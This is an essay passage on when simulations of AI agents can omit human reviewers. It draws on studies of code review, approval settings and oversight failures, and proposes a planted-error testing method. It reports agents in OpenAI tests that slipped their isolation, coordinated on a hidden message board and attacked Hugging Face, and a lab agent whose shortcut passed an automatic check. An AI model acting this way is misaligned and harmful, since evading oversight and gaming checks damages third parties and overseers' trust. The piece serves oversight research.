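The same summary reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupt more often. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to interrupting the agent as it works.

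More interruptions don't necessarily mean more human influence. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, but a user who has turned off approval requests has to interrupt instead, so some of the new interruptions probably replace refusals. The study also compares different people, and those with 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The study's text, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

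Later figures suggest that close supervision now takes more time. In a report covering October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Few people would watch every action for that long. Auto mode became the default in August, so many users have since had to turn on manual approval if they want it.

### More code than reviewers can read

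In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can examine before it takes effect. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

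The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later 310. Applying the shares reported by He and colleagues to these numbers gives a rough count of what happened to the pull requests in each period.

| Review received | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
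| Any human review | 89 of 100 | 211 of 310 (68%) |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 of 100 | 65 of 310 (21%) |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 of 100 | 146 of 310 (47%) |
| No human review | 11 of 100 | 99 of 310 (32%) |
| Automated AI review | 19 of 100 | 260 of 310 (84%) |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but on a much smaller share of the total. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, so nearly all the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The number of pull requests that no reviewer looked at grew ninefold.

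The effect of leaving reviewers out of a simulation depends on how many pull requests it includes. If reviewers change a pull request only by commenting on it, leaving them out could alter the probability of any outcome for a single pull request by at most 39 percentage points before the target and 21 points afterwards. But in a batch of 20, if reviewers decide independently whether to comment on each one, the chance of at least one comment is 99% even after the target.

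Less human review had no visible effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The comments that people stopped making may have prevented few serious faults, which would support leaving human reviewers out of a simulation. Or automated reviewers may have caught the same faults, in which case a simulation must include those automated reviewers. He and colleagues warn that their measures do not capture outages, hidden defects or code that becomes hard to maintain.

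A developer may still have carefully read a pull request that had no reviewer, since in most cases a developer had directed the AI tool and submitted the result. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending, so review may have changed more slowly elsewhere.

Human review also continued to delay work. In 2026, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written comment took more than about 73 hours from first draft to completion, up from 63 hours before the surge. The company's overall delays fell only because more pull requests received no written comments. Late in the study, the company began to approve some pull requests automatically.

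Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though maintainers may have read some of them without leaving a record. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. *On Autopilot* (2026) also found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

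Code from people who run many agents at once gets the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organizations and counted how many pull requests had a formal review by a person other than the author. The rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI, but fell below 30% for these "fleet operators." Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, so AI can't explain the whole gap. For AI-written pull requests in general, the typical gap was eight percentage points, and it disappeared when results were weighted by contributor.

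Agents reviewing other agents' code may be the best-documented case of agents interacting in ordinary work, though many developers still supervise them. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), between 13% and 23% of developers, depending on the use, let AI write review comments on its own, and 14% had agents assign reviewing agents to pull requests. Of those who received AI comments on code they were reviewing, 89% checked whether the comments were valid.

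### A correct answer from the wrong method

Human review can fail even when experts have plenty of time. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, carried out for the research institute Data & Society. The laboratory's team gives agents small research tasks, lets them run without continuous supervision and examines the results afterwards.

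One task was to measure how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the result passed the automatic check. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

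Such reviews are slow because agents leave long records. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. They add that a pause button doesn't help people who can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it.

Agents don't reliably catch these errors for one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used an AI model to label 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The errors typically began less than a fifth of the way through the run, so a person watching live would often have had time to step in.

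A simulation of one laboratory run can leave out the team, because nobody intervenes until the run ends, but a simulation of the whole project has to include the team, because it rewrites tasks and checks after finding a shortcut like this one. But because the team's job is to test agents, it probably reads their records more closely than scientists who only want an answer. In an ordinary laboratory, the one-fly result might have gone straight into a paper.

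### Five days in July at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board. Between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13, they sent over 70,000 messages and files, or nearly ten a minute. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

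This was close to an agent-only simulation with real consequences. The tests had no users, and OpenAI didn't detect the activity until July 19, so its staff couldn't have responded to the messages as they appeared. METR couldn't explain why many agents stopped early on July 12, so human influence isn't entirely ruled out.

OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

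| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Agent runs continued |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to a test in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | A second alert revealed that agents had compromised a shared internal system | Staff took the system offline and withdrew the agents' access |
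| July 7 | No new warning | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| July 19 | A third alert showed unusual activity | Staff began to investigate |
| July 20 | Evidence connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in | Staff stopped the tests |

The attack began on July 11, two weeks after the June alert and more than six weeks after the first signs in May. OpenAI took another nine days to connect its agents to the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company publicly accepted responsibility on July 21. Even a slow review could have been finished in the weeks before the attack, so machine speed is a poor explanation for the failure.

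Volume explains somewhat more. If each message took 30 seconds to read, five people reading around the clock could have kept up with the board, but the messages were only part of what the agents did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and the records of individual runs were extremely long. METR's investigators had about 1,300 of these records and used AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe those agents as often unreliable.

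Staff didn't need to read everything to find the attack, though. METR estimates that by the afternoon of July 11, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned it. A random sample of four would have had a 97% chance of including at least one of these. But the reader would have needed to know that the board existed and to understand messages full of the agents' own abbreviations.

The more serious problem was that knowledge of the board didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. Responders had linked it to a test on June 27, but when OpenAI repaired its systems on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't know about the board or understand its importance. Fortune's earlier *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) says that OpenAI discovered the messages and shut them down in early July. Both accounts may be accurate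 if some staff knew about the messages and the leaders did not. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

The July 5 shutdown also shows that human intervention can change what agents do without solving the problem. It ended the existing exchange of messages, but agents started a new board three days later. A simulation of July 8 to 13 could leave out OpenAI's staff, but one that began in late June would have to include the shutdown and the decision to resume testing, because both were part of the conditions in which the second board appeared.

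The incident is weak evidence about agents in ordinary companies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models ran with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was mainly responsible. In a later test, OpenAI found that its usual instructions and software for ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but the set-up in the incident did differ from normal use. A lack of human oversight alone is not a reason to expect the same behavior from agents that run with normal safeguards.

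### Which work could do without people in a simulation

How long a simulation can leave people out depends on how long the agents really work before someone changes their course.

| Work | Usual time before a person can respond | What a simulation without people can show |
|---|---|---|
| Office agents with short, fixed tasks | Ten steps or fewer | A single answer or suggestion |
| Programming with a user present | Under a minute, occasionally 45 minutes or more | One uninterrupted turn |
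| Code that waits for human review | Until a reviewer opens it | The code as submitted, but not as merged |
| Fleets of programming agents with automated review | Possibly never for a given change | Most individual changes, if it includes the automated reviewers |
| Large internal tests at an AI laboratory | Days, if alerts go unheeded | The agents' behavior until staff notice a problem |

The fleets and the internal tests come closest to operating without people. In both, one person or team starts far more agent activity than they can review. Staff could intervene, because neither depends on agents acting within fractions of a second, as trading programs do. But they have other work, trust the automated checks or don't realize that something needs their attention.

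In software development, the trend is towards less human review. The strongest evidence comes from He and colleagues, who followed one company for more than two years, and the results for fleet operators suggest the same trend. There is no comparable record for other office work. Pan and colleagues surveyed teams only once, and they think teams may choose to keep humans frequently involved even as agents improve.

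An accident can also reverse the trend quickly. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. It also plans to monitor its agents more closely and create a central process for handling incidents. If those changes work, a simulation that accurately described OpenAI's tests in early July would not describe its next tests well.

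## How to test whether a simulation needs people in it

A description of OpenAI's new controls isn't enough to tell whether they change its agents' behavior a great deal or hardly at all. A researcher can find out by measuring what people do in a deployment and then running the simulation with and without people.

### Measuring what people do

In this invented example, a firm uses 500 agents to buy supplies from other companies' selling agents. The agents make 10,000 purchases in a five-day week, and any purchase above $1,000 waits for one of two reviewers. A researcher takes five measurements.

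| Measurement | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Purchases per reviewer | 5,000 a week |
| Share of purchases reviewed | 4%, or 400 a week |
| Time per decision | 90 seconds, after an average wait of two hours |
| Share of decisions that change a purchase | 2%, or eight a week |
| Planted errors caught | 32 of 40 gross errors, 2 of 40 small overcharges |

The first four come from the firm's logs, and the fifth from the planted-error test that Reid and colleagues recommend. Some of the planted errors can be replays of past near misses. If the right answer to a past case isn't obvious, someone first judges it without time pressure, and the researcher compares that judgment with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. The firm's software must cancel the planted orders before they reach a seller.

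The other measurements can't replace the planted errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of an agent's work. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Asking reviewers how well they are doing doesn't help much either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

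Forty planted errors is also a small sample. If reviewers catch 32 of them, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. If reviewers sometimes have more work than they can handle, the researcher needs separate rates for busy and quiet days.

### Running the simulation three ways

The reviewers change about eight purchases a week, so almost every week contains an intervention and the intervention bound rules out very little. The researcher has to compare results directly:

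1. **Without people.** A program approves every request at once.
2. **With a modeled reviewer.** A program draws a waiting time from the firm's logs, then refuses each kind of error at the measured rate.
3. **With real people on a sample.** Paid reviewers judge requests from part of the simulation.

Before she starts, she decides how large a difference would matter. She chooses 1% for the average cost of a purchase and five percentage points for the share of weeks with a loss above $10,000.

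Without people, the simulated agents pay an average of $103 for goods they could have bought for $100. In addition, about one purchase in 50,000 goes badly wrong. An agent orders pallets instead of boxes, for example, and the firm loses $20,000. That makes 0.2 costly mistakes a week on average. If they occur independently, the share of weeks with at least one is

$$1 - e^{-0.2} \approx 18\%$$

These orders all exceed $1,000, so they all reach a reviewer. The modeled reviewer stops 80% of them, which leaves 0.04 a week and reduces the share of bad weeks to about 4%.

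The reviewer hardly changes the average cost. Averaged over 10,000 purchases, the costly mistakes add $0.40 per purchase without a reviewer and $0.08 with one. The reviewer's other changes save about $50 each, or $0.04 per purchase.

Human reviewers need ten hours to review each simulated week, so reviewing all 200 weeks would take 2,000 hours. Instead, the researcher finds the 36 weeks in which the agents made a costly mistake and picks out the day each mistake happened. She mixes those days with 36 ordinary ones, and the reviewers work through all 72 in 144 hours. They stop 27 of the 36 mistakes, or 75%.

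| Outcome | Without people | Modeled reviewer | Real people, estimated from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per purchase | $103.40 | $103.04 | $103.06 |
| Weeks with a loss above $10,000 | 18% | 4% | 5% |

The researcher can leave people out of the simulation when she is studying average prices, but not large losses. The modeled reviewer is accurate enough for both. If the real reviewers had stopped only half the mistakes, about 10% of weeks would have had a large loss, and she would have had to correct the model.

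Comparing transcripts would have been misleading because a single refusal changes every later message in a negotiation, even if the final price is the same. Comparing only averages, a common shortcut, would have hidden the large losses. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that most compared averages with human data, while fewer compared how much individuals varied.

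Replaying recorded days shows whether people catch a mistake, but not what the agents do after a refusal. Testing that requires people to take part while the simulation runs. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten people who each supervised an agent organizing a seminar series. Other language models played the invited speakers, and a simulated day took only a minute or two.

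Participants' self-reported reliance on the agent rose from 4.90 on the first day to 5.75 on the second, on a seven-point scale. After the first session, one participant said they would spend less time checking individual emails the next day. A single session may therefore make people look more careful than they will be later. Compressing weeks into minutes also removes the interruptions and forgetting that affect real reviewers.

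### Language models as reviewers

Measured rates are a better way to simulate the reviewer than a language model playing the role. If the model sees each request in a fresh conversation, it judges the five-hundredth as it would have judged the first. It also reads every request in full, whereas a person may skim. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) notes that language models fail to form realistic habits, and approving without reading is largely a habit.

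The best evidence comes from models that play customers rather than reviewers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such models with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

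More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. In a small trial, instructions based on these findings made one model behave more like a person in some respects, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user shifted agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points. Standard checks can also miss a biased simulated user. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), three sets of tests all failed to detect a simulated user that favored one agent, even though the bias changed the agents' rankings.

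When language models act as reviewers, the options they are given affect their decisions. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) gave two models an explicit menu of actions. One stopped changing correct decisions to wrong ones, but it also began to decline useful interventions. The other still changed some correct decisions to wrong ones.

A simple program that refuses at measured rates is easier to check, and a researcher can add fatigue to it, as Turan did. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), the simulated reviewer improves during a warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve. These curves are assumptions, so the researcher should fit her own to how people respond to planted errors at different times of day. She still can't use the program to predict how people would respond to a kind of mistake that nobody planted.

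Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Researchers should report whether the main conclusions hold with both simulated users and people. This plan also suits tests that use simulated reviewers.

### When the design of the test creates the result

A reviewer can appear to prevent losses that something else in the test prevented. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) found this kind of error in their own simulation of hotel bookings. A buying agent and a selling agent negotiated over a room with options such as breakfast or a view. Zhu and Chang tested two marketplace rules together. One blocked talk about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives, and the other stopped sellers from forcing extras into the basic package.

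The rules seemed to substantially increase the combined gain of buyers and sellers. But sellers under the rules could list optional extras, and a program chose the best combination for the buyer. The other sellers had to offer a single package, which the buyer could only accept or reject. Zhu and Chang then gave both groups the same offer format and way of choosing.

| Size of the Qwen2.5 model | Apparent gain in the original test | Gain with matching formats | 95% interval with matching formats |
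|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to +23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to +56.6 |

Most of the apparent benefit for the smallest model had come from the better offer format, and for the middle model the effect changed sign. The remaining gain for the largest model was also unstable. Zhu and Chang ran the four buyers with the biggest gains three more times each, and the average gain fell from +229 to +37.6, with an interval that included zero. The biggest gains are likely to shrink when rerun, because some of them were big by luck.

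The sellers didn't clearly follow their incentives, either. A seller told to push harder for profit earned less than one with the standard instructions (33.8 compared with 57.5), although this check covered only three buyers. Zhu and Chang therefore call their original result invalid and the corrected one inconclusive. They used small, older models and don't claim that marketplace rules are useless.

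Adding a reviewer to a simulation can introduce the same kind of mismatch. An agent may have to summarize its order to request approval, and writing the summary may lead it to notice a mistake. The purchasing agents should therefore write the same request in all three versions, even when a program approves it automatically. Another run, in which the program approves every request after the measured delay, would separate the effect of waiting from the effect of human judgment.

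Zhu and Chang also replaced the selling agent with simple programs whose behavior they knew. The two rules reduced the combined gain by 24.5 when the seller maximized profit, but increased it by 18.7 when the seller forced wasteful extras on buyers. Buyers gained 44.0 in both cases, so a study that measured only buyers' gains would have missed the difference. The equivalent check for human review is to simulate a perfect reviewer that stops every costly mistake. If losses still don't fall, the simulation or the measurement is faulty.

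### Counting runs instead of agents

Each run, which here is one simulated week, counts as one independent observation. The 500 purchasing agents in it can't be counted separately because they deal with the same sellers, and one agent's mistake may lead others to repeat it.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested how much interaction changes agents that start as copies. Each run had eight copies of one model, half with one private briefing and half with another. In some runs the agents spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget, and in others they had the same two briefings but never interacted. All the agents took a ten-question personality test before and after their run.

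Interaction shifted the answers by an extra 0.92 points in one budget scenario and 0.91 in the other, summed over five traits. Agents that spent the 30 rounds writing alone showed about three-quarters of that shift, and the remaining difference could be due to chance, so the experiment is weaker evidence for a social effect than its title suggests. Runs are still the right unit of analysis because agents that read one another's messages can influence one another even if their personality scores don't change.

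The cost of ignoring this depends on how similar agents in the same run are. If each run has $m$ agents and the correlation between them is $r$, counting agents as independent exaggerates the amount of evidence by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)r$$

Zheng and colleagues estimated correlations between −0.079 and 0.129. At the highest correlation, the exaggeration was a factor of about 1.9 with eight agents. It would be about 65 with 500 agents, so a whole run would provide about as much information as eight independent agents.

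A few large runs can't make up for this. With three runs of each version, the six results can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Even if every result from one version is higher than every result from the other, a standard two-sided permutation test gives a p-value of 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold. With four runs of each version, the p-value can be as low as 0.03.

Measuring rare losses takes many more simulated weeks. If the researcher simulates only five weeks without people, there is a 37% chance that none of them will contain a costly mistake. With 200 weeks of each version, with and without people, the researcher can estimate the 14-percentage-point reduction in weeks with a costly mistake to within about six points either way.

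### Multiplying by a safety factor

A researcher who can't measure the people might try to allow for them with a margin of error. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose such a margin for simulations in general. If a failure occurs at rate $p$ in the simulation, they estimate its rate in the deployment as

$$p \times n$$

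The safety factor $n$ depends on the simulation's external validity, which is how well its results hold in the real setting. The factor is small for a well-tested simulation of a simple environment and larger for a simulation of a complex one.

This is a sensible reminder that simulations can miss danger, but choosing the factor takes judgment. A factor of five would have covered most of the OpenAI forecasts described earlier, though the worst forecast needed a factor of about 21. Past comparisons between simulated and real failure rates can guide the choice if the deployments are similar.

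The factor can also move the estimate in the wrong direction when the simulation leaves out people. In the purchasing example, a factor of three would raise the estimated share of bad weeks from 18% to 54%, although the share with reviewers is about 5%. Reid and colleagues say a simulation should include monitoring and intervention, and they don't offer the factor as a replacement for oversight.

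Multiplying the simulated failure rate by a factor can't account for a failure that never occurs in the simulation, because the result is still zero. If 200 runs contain no failure, the simulated rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and a cautious researcher could multiply that limit instead. But this helps only with failures the simulation can produce. A model of Knight Capital's router that left out the company's staff could never have produced the repair that spread the fault to seven more servers.

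Reid and colleagues warn against treating an absence of failures as proof of safety, and recommend provoking rare failures. To test whether a simulation needs people, a researcher could do this by adding a reviewer who is away for a day, a reviewer who approves everything, or an engineer who makes a bad repair.

A small real-world trial can mislead in the opposite direction. Reid and colleagues point out that people may supervise a pilot more closely than the full deployment, which can hide problems that emerge once they step back. A simulated reviewer based on the pilot's catch rates would probably catch more problems than real reviewers will in the full deployment.

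### What a published study should report

*ODD+LLM* already proposes that researchers describe the timing of a simulation. An agent-only study should also describe the people it left out:

- who can instruct, approve, interrupt or reconfigure the agents in the real deployment, and which of these powers the simulation includes
- how many actions each responsible person has to oversee, for the busiest people as well as on average
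- the share of actions that people review, how long they take, how often they change something and how many planted errors they catch
- what the simulation does when an action would normally need approval
- how much time the simulation covers, and how long the real agents usually run before somebody changes what they do
- whether the agents' prompts mention human review
- how many independent runs each result rests on
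- which results the researchers compared with and without people, and whether leaving people out probably makes the others too high or too low

Many researchers won't have access to the deployment and will have to write "not measured" beside several of these. Readers can then see which claims depend on a guess about what people would have done.
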